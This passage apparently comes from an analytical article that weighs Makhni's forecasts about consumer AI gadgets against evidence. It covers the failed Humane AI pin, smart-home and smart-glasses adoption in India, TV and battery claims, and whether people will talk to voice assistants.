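The clip-on agent is harder to reconcile with his remark about AI pins, because an AI pin is a clip-on agent. The best-known one, from the American company Humane, went on sale in 2024 for $699. It attached to clothing, took spoken requests and was meant to reduce the time people spent looking at their phones. Reviewers found it slow and unreliable. In February 2025 Humane sold most of its assets to HP and switched off its servers, and the pins lost nearly all their functions. Makhni didn't say what the next clip-on would do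 differently. Better models would help, but a small device with a tiny battery will probably still depend on a phone or a data centre to run most of its AI.

He also gave the magazine a good test for these products when it asked about connected homes. He said Indians would automate their homes once it was as "frictionless as UPI", but for now it took a router, an app, three firmware updates and a YouTube tutorial. Smart glasses also do poorly on that test, because they need charging and pairing with a phone, and many wearers need prescription lenses. Ray-Ban Meta glasses went on sale in India in 2025 from 29,900 rupees, more than the phone on the college bus costs. They may well become popular with people who can afford premium phones, but ownership by "everybody" looks a long way off.

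His list of coming products also included 150-inch micro-LED televisions, which he expected to cost less than a 75-inch set does now, although Samsung launched a 110-inch model in India in 2023 at about 1.15 crore (11.5 million) rupees. He also expected phones that need charging once a month. To last a month, a phone that now runs for two days would have to use a fifteenth of the power or carry a battery with 15 times the capacity, and running more AI on the device would make this harder.

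The prediction that people will talk to AI more has better support. The Currency reported that people were already talking to their gadgets constantly, including on pavements and in open-plan offices, and that hundreds of millions of Amazon devices could use Alexa+, the company's generative-AI assistant. These are mostly phones and speakers that people already own, so an agent can spread without a new clip-on device. Some people will refuse to talk to AI. The Oman Observer columnist compared Siri to a "big fake sister who is always listening in" and blocked it.

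Voice also suits some of Makhni's examples better than others. An agent could arrange a time with three friends by speech alone, since it only has to report the answer. Choosing a restaurant or a seat on a flight usually means comparing several options and checking the price, which most people can do faster on a screen than by listening to a list.
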